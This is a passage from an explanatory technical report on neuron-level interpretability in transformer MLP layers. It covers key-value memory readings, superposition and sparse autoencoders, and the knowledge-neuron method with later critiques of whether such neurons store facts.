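# Neuron-level findings in the MLP layers of transformer language models since 2021

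## What an MLP neuron is, and why researchers doubted it as a unit

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It consists of a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a "feed-forward layer", then processes each position separately through a wide hidden layer. A neuron is one unit of that hidden layer. Small models have tens of thousands of neurons, and large models have hundreds of thousands or more.

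Researchers have long asked whether single neurons, or small groups of them, do anything that a person can name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how by 2015 some were inspecting individual neurons in recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, and finding some that tracked quotes or brackets. Since 2021, researchers have asked the same question about the MLP neurons of transformers. A yes would be convenient, because the model would already be divided into parts with known functions. Around 2022 and 2023, many researchers decided that the answer was mostly no and turned to units that a second network learns from the model's activations. Work published in 2026 has reopened the question.

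### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer reads from it and adds a vector to it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

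Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position, after normalisation. Leaving out constant bias terms, an MLP layer of the older kind adds this to it:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i a_i\,v_i,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{GELU}(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. The dot product $k_i\cdot x$ measures how far the residual stream $x$ points along the input weights. The GELU function converts this number into the activation $a_i$, and the neuron adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Training fixes $k_i$ and $v_i$, so the neuron's output differs between texts only through $a_i$.

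GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Its minimum is about −0.17. A GELU neuron therefore either adds its output vector or adds almost nothing.

Most current models use a gated MLP instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several gated designs, among them SwiGLU, in which the activation is a product of two terms:

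$$a_i=\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

Swish is $z$ times the logistic function of $z$, and its curve looks much like GELU's. Each neuron now has a gate vector $g_i$, a second input vector $u_i$ and the output vector $v_i$. The extra vector adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The SwiGLU model still filled in missing text better than the baseline (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better). Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all adopted the design, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

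The gate affects how a neuron can be interpreted, because it lets the same neuron add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. If the gate term $g_i\cdot x$ is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when $u_i\cdot x$ is 2 and about −5.7 when $u_i\cdot x$ is −2. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) treat this property as central in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A smaller complication is that Swish dips slightly below zero, so a weakly negative gate term reverses the sign. With a gate term of −1 and a second term of 2, the activation is about −0.5.

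It makes sense, then, to treat the two signs of a gated neuron's activation as two responses, or neuron poles, which may have no obvious connection. A researcher who looks only at the texts with the highest activations misses the negative pole. Which pole ends up positive after training is arbitrary because, as Gerstner and Schütze note, flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

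### Neurons as keys and values

The best-known interpretation of the sum over neurons comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020; usually cited as 2021). Geva and colleagues noted that most research on transformers had focused on attention, although MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters. They proposed that each neuron's input weights $k_i$ act as a key, which matches some pattern in the preceding text, and that its output vector $v_i$ acts as the stored value, which raises the scores of tokens likely to follow that pattern. The layer compares $x$ with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the matches. Earlier "neural memory" networks worked almost the same way, except that their match strengths had to sum to one.

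Their evidence came from a model that is now small and old, with 16 layers and 247 million parameters. It was trained on Wikipedia and used ReLU neurons, whose activation is zero for any negative input. To test the keys, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons and took the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the passages. In the lower nine layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, often just a shared last word. In the higher layers, they had more to do with meaning, such as passages about television shows.

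This is suggestive, but the standard of evidence was low. Three passages out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, and only one person judged each neuron. Neurons also averaged 3.6 patterns each, which hardly suggests that each has a single function. One neuron in the fifth layer fired on passages ending in "press", whether the word meant pushing a button or the news media. It also fired on a passage about news that did not contain the word.

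The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the model's output embeddings to score every token, then checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that came next in the neuron's strongest training passage. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. They suggested that the lower layers may work in a different space from the output embeddings.

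They also found that a single neuron rarely determines a prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of examples, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual neuron in it.

The key-value reading has held up better than the particular numbers. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) extend it to SwiGLU in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, since the layer's output is still a sum of activations times output vectors. The only change is that a gated neuron's "key" is no longer a single vector, because two vectors determine when it fires.

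### Why the hidden layer has natural axes

The nonlinearity in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately. This is a reason to study the neurons rather than some rotated mixture of them, even though any vector space has endlessly many possible sets of axes.

Two ReLU neurons with inputs 1 and −1 have activations (1, 0). If we instead rotate the input pair by 45 degrees, to roughly (1.41, 0), apply ReLU, which changes nothing, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). Rotating the hidden layer therefore changes what the network computes, so its axes are part of the design. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

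The residual stream has no privileged basis by design. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes. On the face of it, then, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as coordinate 212, to mean anything in particular. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore reserve the word "neuron" for axes of a privileged basis.

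In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times those of any other, although in theory no coordinate should be special. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream itself. They provisionally attributed the extreme coordinates to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. The coordinates therefore seem to be a side effect of training that is unnecessary for the model's performance.

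Some papers treat the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the layer has summed its output vectors, as neurons. These are residual-stream coordinates, and no nonlinearity acts on them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned units used this baseline, which puts neurons at a disadvantage. In this report, "neuron" always means a hidden unit, and its activation is its value after the nonlinearity.

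### Mixed neurons and the turn to learned features

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation that the model represents, such as "this text is French". A privileged basis makes each feature more likely to line up with a single neuron, but does not guarantee it.

Neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and such neurons are called polysemantic. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour on both of the unrelated things, which few reports of polysemantic neurons show. Still, Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they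 had had limited success in finding interpretable neurons, apart from some very early in the model that responded to clusters of similar short phrases. They built most of their framework on models with no MLP layers.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This is possible because, although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. An active feature also produces a small signal along every direction that overlaps with its own, which is called interference. When features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, interference is low because few features are active at the same time.

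Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, an active feature registers at about 31 percent of its strength on each neighbour and negatively on the other two. A nonlinearity can remove the negative values and some of the positive interference. If large models do the same, most neurons will take part in many features and look polysemantic. Whether they do is very uncertain, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in language models a hypothesis.

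Superposition also suggested a remedy. If each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions out of a long list, then an algorithm might recover the list, a problem that mathematicians already knew as sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) made this argument and applied a simple tool to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites a model's activations $h$ in two steps:

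$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}f+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $h$. Training pushes $\hat h$ to match $h$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero, so a few active units, each with its own direction in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, must reconstruct each activation vector. Researchers inspect these units instead of neurons and generally call them features as well, although a given unit may not match a property that the model uses.

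In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic, where they worked, announced that "there are better units of analysis than individual neurons" and that the method had split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. That settled the choice of unit for many researchers. But an SAE only approximates the layer's output. In tests by Ye and colleagues, SAEs on a middle layer accounted for about 70 percent of the variance in the MLP output of Gemma-2-2B and 59 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons account for all of it, because the layer computes its output from them.

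### Firing, output and ablation

Researchers may call a neuron a "French neuron" or a "date neuron" based on quite different kinds of evidence. Much of the disagreement about neurons comes from confusing one kind of evidence with another.

The most common evidence is about what makes the neuron fire. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record the neuron's activations, and look for what the passages that activate it strongly have in common. This shows a correlation with the input, but not whether the rest of the model uses the neuron.

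Other evidence concerns what the neuron adds to the output. Multiplying $v_i$ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits the neuron directly raises or lowers. In the last MLP layer, this is nearly the neuron's whole effect, apart from the final normalisation. A neuron in an early layer also affects the output through later layers that use its output, and its direct effect on the logits may matter little. The near-zero agreement that Geva and colleagues found in their lower layers shows that the direct effect may reveal little there, even for neurons with recognisable firing patterns.

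The remaining test is to change the neuron's activation and measure how the model's output changes. Researchers can ablate the neuron, which means replacing its activation with a fixed value while the rest of the model runs as usual, or they can increase the activation. The ideal case combines this evidence with evidence about when the neuron fires. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for "blue" that fires on the word and stays near zero otherwise. Changing its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue-related things.

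Zero ablation sets $a_i$ to 0, which removes $a_i v_i$ from the layer's output. Mean ablation sets it to $\bar a_i$, the neuron's average over some dataset, which changes the output by $(\bar a_i-a_i)\,v_i$. The two can have very different effects. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on nearly all text and 2.5 on French, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers depend on, and the model may get worse at everything, including French. Setting it to its average of about 2.0 removes only what was specific to French. Arora and colleagues use mean ablation in their main tests because zeros may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

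Mean ablation also depends on the choice of dataset. If the researcher averages over French text alone, the replacement value is 2.5 and the ablation removes nothing of interest. Under either method, a neuron may be involved even if ablating it makes no visible difference, because other neurons may perform the same function. Many experiments therefore ablate whole groups at once.

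## Finding the neurons behind a fact with integrated gradients

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) started from a fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, and looked for the neurons that contributed most to the answer, whereas Geva and colleagues started from a neuron and looked for the texts that activated it. Dai, Dong and colleagues called the neurons they found "knowledge neurons", on the hypothesis that MLP layers store facts and that these neurons express them. Researchers still use the method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for instance, applies it to find neurons linked to a model's knowledge about social bias.

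### Scoring a neuron's contribution

Dai and colleagues studied BERT, a transformer that fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer (Ireland, capital, Dublin). They turned each fact into a prompt with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and recorded the probability that BERT gave to the right answer. Then they scored every MLP neuron, at the position of the blank, by its contribution to that probability.

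A simple score would be the neuron's activation times the gradient, which is the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. But the gradient only describes small changes around the current activation, and by then the probability may have levelled off. Suppose the activation is $a=3$ and the probability of the answer is

$$P(a)=\sigma(2a-2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $P(3)$ is about 0.98 and $P(0)$ is about 0.12, so the neuron has raised the probability by 0.86. At $a=3$, however, the curve is almost flat. Its slope there is 0.035, and activation times gradient comes to only 0.11.

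Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an even starker case. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, yet its gradient at 2 is exactly zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to choose a baseline, move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual value, and average the gradient along the way. With a baseline of zero, the score of a neuron is

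$$\mathrm{Attr}=a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

where $P'$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (neuron off) to 1 (actual activation). In the example, the slope peaks at 0.5 when the activation is 1 and averages about 0.29 over the whole path. Three times 0.29 is about 0.86, the true change. This has to come out right, because the integral of a slope is the total rise. Sundararajan and colleagues prove a more general version: when several variables move together, their scores add up to the total change in the output.

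A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues took the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{Attr}\approx\frac{a}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,a\right)$$

For the example this gives 0.85.

When only one neuron's activation changes, as in the formula, its score almost exactly equals the drop in the correct answer's probability under zero ablation of that neuron. Ablating every neuron separately would take one run of the model per neuron, and BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons. Following the formula literally would be even slower, at 20 gradient computations per neuron for each prompt. A fact with nine prompts would need 6.6 million gradient computations, far too many for the 13.3 seconds that Dai and colleagues report. Presumably they changed many neurons together, so that one computation served them all. In that case, a single neuron's score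 only approximates the effect of ablating it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes gradient scoring in general as a way to narrow down the candidates that takes little compute, and says researchers should then test those candidates by intervening on them.

### Filtering by paraphrase

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. They expected some of these neurons to be related to the prompt's grammar or wording instead of the fact. To remove them, they phrased each fact in several ways (for example "X is produced by Y" and "Y and its product X") and kept only the neurons that passed the threshold in most phrasings.

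For each relation, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" first kept the neurons that passed the attribution threshold in more than 70 percent of a fact's prompts. It then raised or lowered this percentage five points at a time until the average fact had between two and five neurons. A looser cut-off would have returned more neurons, so the small number per fact is a result of the method's settings and is weak evidence of how concentrated the model's knowledge is.

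The filter also lets through neurons that have no special connection to the fact. Every paraphrase names the same subject and calls for the same answer, so a neuron that responds to any mention of Ireland can pass, and so can one that makes "Dublin" more likely in any context. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) instead keeps the subject fixed and varies which fact about it the prompt calls for, to find neurons tied to the subject. The code repository *knowledge neurons*, a replication by the research group EleutherAI, lists prompts that express a different fact in the same way, another missing control, among its planned improvements.

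### What suppressing and doubling the neurons did

The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset of expert-written prompt templates. Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. They ran their experiments on BERT-base-cased, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The overlap within a relation is about 30% of a typical fact's neurons, which suggests that some of them relate to capitals or birthplaces in general. The near-zero overlap between relations is better evidence that the method finds something specific, but some neurons could still be tied to particular subjects, because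 two randomly chosen facts rarely have the same subject.

A baseline used the same procedure but scored each neuron by its activation. It returned a similar number of neurons (3.96 per fact), but even pairs of facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them on average. Many of these neurons apparently fire strongly on almost any prompt.

The main test was to change the activations of a fact's neurons and measure the probability of the correct answer. Setting the activations to zero lowered that probability by 29.03 percent on average, against 1.47 percent for the baseline's neurons. Doubling them raised it by 31.17 percent, while doubling the baseline's neurons lowered it by 1.27 percent. The technology news site Synced (2021) reported larger effects from the first version of the paper, a drop of 37 percent and a rise of 46 percent. EleutherAI's replication on a slightly different BERT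 model found similar results, except that setting activations to zero affected unrelated facts a little more.

The effect is strikingly large for about four neurons out of 36,864, but it is weaker evidence that they store the fact than it seems. The changes are relative, so an average drop would take an answer's probability from 0.60 to about 0.43, and the model might well still rank that answer first. Most of the probability comes from elsewhere. The test is also close to the selection rule, since a neuron gets a high score when moving it from zero to its actual activation raises the probability. Setting the neurons back to zero and seeing the probability fall therefore checks that the approximation works.

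Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised similar doubts about the first version in a comment on a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). He accepted that changing a few neurons could disrupt the retrieval of a fact, but argued that a working system can be fragile, so disrupting it does not show where the knowledge is. He also thought that searching directly for neurons whose removal did damage would probably work at least as well as the attribution method. The success of doubling did not impress him either, because he would expect it for any neuron with a large gradient on the prompt.

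Dai and colleagues also tested when the neurons fire on text from outside ParaRel. They collected web passages through the Bing search engine. On passages that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, the average activation was 0.485. On passages with only the subject, and a random word blanked out, it was 0.019, and on random passages it was −0.018. The baseline's neurons averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three. Among passages that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons for the capital fired most on ones that called Dublin the capital, with an average activation of 6.36 for the top passage. The weakest passage, at −0.30, was about a Dublin experience in "Ireland's famed city". (GELU never goes below about −0.17, so these figures are probably inputs to the nonlinearity.)

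This supports the claim that the neurons generalise beyond the prompts used to find them, but the controls are loose. The passages in the first group differ from the others in what is blanked out as well as in what they express, so a neuron that fires whenever the blank calls for a city name would also score well. Christiano found the result for the top passages unsurprising, since neurons selected on prompts combining a country, its capital and the word "capital" should fire less when one of the three is absent.

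### Rewriting and erasing facts

If a neuron's output vector holds part of a fact, changing the vector should change the fact. Dai and colleagues tried this on ten randomly chosen facts per relation that BERT had learned. They left out any neuron that belonged to 10 percent or more of the other facts with the same relation. For each remaining neuron, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer $t$ from the output vector and added eight times the embedding of a new answer $t'$:

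$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-e_t+8\,e_{t'}$$

The model changed its answer in 48.5 percent of cases and gave the intended new answer in 34.4 percent. Making the same edit to the same number of random neurons changed 4.7 percent of answers and never produced the intended one.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* measured the side effects of its edits in perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On prompts with the same relation, editing knowledge neurons did less damage than editing random neurons, raising perplexity by 8.4 compared with 10.1. On prompts about other relations it did more damage, raising perplexity by 7.2 compared with 4.3. The paper nonetheless describes the edits as having little negative influence.

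A success rate of about one in three is a real result for such a crude edit, and it answers Christiano's complaint that the first version offered only three examples. His main objection still applies. Adding the direction of a new answer to the output of any active neuron should push the model towards that answer, whether or not the neuron stored the old one. The edit makes this problem worse by adding the new answer eight times as strongly as it removes the old one. Random neurons are a weak control because many of them will be nearly inactive on the prompt, so changing their output vectors will have little effect. Other strongly active neurons would have been a fairer comparison.

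In a second trial, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tried to erase whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, it set to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the relation's facts.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation | Rise in perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 1.1% |
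| Country of citizenship | 28 → 38 (+37%) | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 10.1% |

The damage is clearly selective, but "erasing" is too strong a word for it. BERT was already doing very badly on places of birth and occupations, so there was little to erase. It was much better at countries of citizenship, and remained fairly good at them afterwards. Dai and colleagues presented both trials as a proof of concept. They also pointed out that they had only examined facts with one-word answers in fill-in-the-blank prompts, and that knowledge can take less explicit forms.

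### Moving the method to GPT-style models

GPT-style models predict the next token from left to right and have no blank to fill. EleutherAI's *knowledge neurons* code therefore scores neurons at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. If the answer is several tokens long, the code averages the gradients over them. ParaRel templates that put the answer (Y) first, such as "Y and its product X", no longer work. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used this code to run the method on GPT-2 XL. The first step returned about 1,000 neurons, and the paraphrase filter cut them to about ten or fewer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried the method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Much the same neurons came up for most prompts, and zeroing them raised the answer's probability.

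Another change replaced the zero baseline, because zero is not always a neutral value for a neuron. As with zero ablation, a path from zero can credit the neuron with a constant that has nothing to do with the fact. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word of the prompt at a time with an uninformative token and started the integral from the neuron's activation on the altered prompt. They judged the two methods by the ratio of an intervention's effect on the fact in question to its effect on an unrelated one. Their version improved this ratio on English facts by only 2 percent in a multilingual BERT and 8 percent in a multilingual GPT, but on Chinese facts by 84 and 44 percent. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared several ways of locating knowledge neurons and chose this one as the most precise.

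Chen and colleagues found knowledge neurons in the early, middle and final layers of the GPT model, so the concentration near the top seen in BERT may be particular to BERT-style models. They also found pairs of neurons in which suppressing either one made little difference, but suppressing both lowered the probability substantially. A method that scores neurons one at a time can easily underrate such pairs.

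Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, dropped the gradients altogether, mainly because of their cost in models with far more neurons than BERT. Their score needs only one ordinary run of the model. Let $r$ be the residual stream just before an MLP layer adds its output, and $w$ the correct next token. The score of neuron $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(i)=\log p(w\mid r+a_i v_i)-\log p(w\mid r)$$

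where $p$ comes from applying the unembedding to the vector straight away, as if no later layers existed. The score therefore captures what the neuron adds directly to the answer and misses anything it does through later layers. It uses only the activation and the output vector, so it applies equally to gated neurons.

They included $r$ because how much an addition matters depends on what is already there, and because only differences between logits affect probabilities. A neuron that adds 3 to the right token's logit and 1 to every other has the same effect as one that adds 6 and 4 to those logits. They took the logarithm because the raw probability barely changes until late in the model. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, using raw increases in probability identified neurons only from layer 23 upwards, while using the logarithmic score also identified some from layer 17.

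Yu and Ananiadou tested the score on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, all with the correct answer among the model's top ten predictions. For each sentence they zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons. The average probability of the answer fell from 7.1 to 3.4 percent in GPT2-large and from 21.5 to 9.2 percent in Llama-7B. The score did better than seven alternatives, but only slightly better than the best alternative for each model, which lowered the probability to 3.6 percent in GPT2-large and 10.0 percent in Llama-7B. When they zeroed the ten most active neurons instead, the probability rose slightly in both models. This suggests that activation, which Dai and colleagues had used as their baseline, was a weak baseline.

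The seven alternatives all took similarly little compute. Yu and Ananiadou did not compare their score with integrated gradients, which they list as a limitation, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, their score loses by using less compute. Later work on circuits of neurons uses another attribution rule, RelP.

They also looked for what activates the high-scoring neurons, which they called "value neurons". They searched earlier layers for "query neurons", whose output vectors align with a value neuron's input weights and so help to activate it. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower MLP layers reduced the answer's probability by about 95 percent in both models, while zeroing 1,000 random ones reduced it by about 1 percent. Most value neurons had output vectors that favoured tokens related to the answer. For example, one in GPT2-large promoted country names such as Chile, Nicaragua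 and Finland. Few query neurons had a recognisable meaning of this kind.

Many value neurons promoted a general type of answer, such as country names, so they can hardly be said to store a single fact. In GPT2-large, 28 percent of the top 300 recurred in more than half of the sentences about the same type of answer, as did 14 percent in Llama-7B. The neurons' effects also largely cancel out. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the positive scores of MLP neurons added up to 77.4, but the total over all neurons was only 2.5 because the negative scores were almost as large. A list of the top ten or even the top 100 neurons leaves out most of this activity.

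Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, used the same scoring to study how editing a fact changes the internal workings of GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B. They added up the scores by layer and compared each model before and after the edit. Middle and later attention layers did most to promote the new answer. MLP layers helped suppress the old answer, but contributed little to the new one in GPT2-XL and only modestly in LLaMA2-7B.

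## Whether knowledge neurons store facts

The term "knowledge neuron" combines three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that certain neurons affect how likely a model is to express a fact. The second is that only a few neurons hold the fact. The third is that editing those neurons changes what the model knows, so that the change carries over to rewordings of the fact and to whatever follows from it. The experiments in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* mostly address the first claim, but later papers usually discuss all three together as the "knowledge neuron thesis".

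Any of these claims can be true even if the stronger ones are false. If 200 neurons each push a model slightly towards "Dublin", changing some of them will affect the answer, although no small group holds the fact. Or a few neurons might produce "Dublin" when someone asks for the capital of Ireland, while others produce "Ireland" when someone asks which country Dublin is the capital of. Editing the first few would then change one answer without changing the model's other answers about Dublin.

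### Whether the neurons affect the answer

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar instead of facts. Grammar makes for a cleaner test because a sentence that needs a plural word has an obvious wrong alternative, the singular, while a question about Canada's capital has countless wrong answers.

Niu and colleagues took their sentences from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences with a single difference that makes one of them ungrammatical. In one set of 1,000 pairs, the difference is a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those"), as in "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They inserted each of the set's 283 distinct combinations of determiner and noun into all 1,000 sentences, so that the two words stayed the same while the context varied. The varied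 contexts took the place of the paraphrases used in the search for facts. Niu and colleagues then searched BERT for neurons that contributed to the determiner, using the original thresholds.

The method identified one neuron in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified another, in the eleventh layer, for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the method can locate the grammatical number of determiners in just two neurons.

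The search also found a third neuron, in the last layer, for about 90 percent of the singular combinations, but the researchers excluded it because it also scored highly for 3 percent of the combinations with "these". When the word to predict was the noun ("Craig explored that grocery store"), the search returned dozens of neurons in BERT. A likely reason is that the determiner is always one of four words, while the nouns vary. If so, some of the neurons that the method finds simply promote particular words.

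Still, the two neurons do affect the model's predictions. Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of every plural modifier that Niu and colleagues tried, including "two", "several" and "various", which they had not used in their search for the neuron. It raised the probability of most singular modifiers. The singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect in the opposite direction. However, suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

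The effect was rarely strong enough to change which word BERT preferred. BERT gave the correct determiner a higher probability than the incorrect one in 100 percent of the pairs before the intervention and in 94.8 percent afterwards. In three related sets of sentences, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. As with the facts in BERT, a large relative change in probability does not always change the model's first choice.

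The search gave similar results for grammar and for facts. Narrowing the list to between two and five neurons meant keeping only those that recurred in a minimum share of the prompts. That minimum ranged from 62 to 78 percent across six patterns of grammatical agreement, and from 52 to 81 percent across six kinds of fact. Both kinds of neurons were mostly in the top layers. A short list of neurons is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special store of facts, because the same procedure returns a short list for other regularities too.

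Niu and colleagues prefer to say that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, because the interventions seldom change the model's choice and the neurons seem to follow superficial cues. A defender of the thesis could reply that grammar is also knowledge, so finding grammar neurons extends the thesis instead of refuting it. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge". The small number of changed choices is more informative, because it means that most of the decision comes from the rest of the model.

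### Whether a few neurons hold a fact

The original search keeps a neuron only if it recurs across most phrasings of a fact. Its final list therefore cannot show how much the neurons differ from one phrasing to the next. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact in the ParaRel dataset, they ran the search separately on every phrasing and computed a consistency score:

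$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons found for more than one phrasing}}{\text{number of neurons found for any phrasing}}$$

This measure is lenient because two phrasings out of eight or nine are enough for a neuron to count as shared. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. They used three search methods: the original one, their own earlier version with a different baseline, and one by another researcher. In GPT-2, 42 percent of facts were inconsistent under all three methods, compared with 55 percent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 percent in LLaMA3-8b.

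These percentages depend on the threshold. When an algorithm chose the threshold that best separated the two groups, the percentages were 53, 70 and 70. The scores themselves are more informative. With the original search method, even the "consistent" facts averaged only 0.21 in GPT-2 and 0.16 in LLaMA3-8b, so roughly four out of five neurons came up for only one phrasing. The inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 in both models.

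However, a low score does not rule out a stable core of neurons. Suppose the search returns three neurons for each of three phrasings, and the only overlap is one neuron common to all three. The search has found seven different neurons, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14, even though one neuron contributes to the answer under every phrasing. Some of the variation may also come from errors in the search methods. At least two of the three methods are variants of integrated gradients, so they could make the same mistakes.

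Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the neurons by editing. They set the MLP weights corresponding to the neurons for one phrasing of a fact to zero, then scored how well this erased the fact under that phrasing and under others.

| Model | Type of fact | Same phrasing | Other phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA2-7b | Consistent | 0.33 | 0.34 |
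| LLaMA2-7b | Inconsistent | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA3-8b | Consistent | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA3-8b | Inconsistent | 0.34 | 0.04 |

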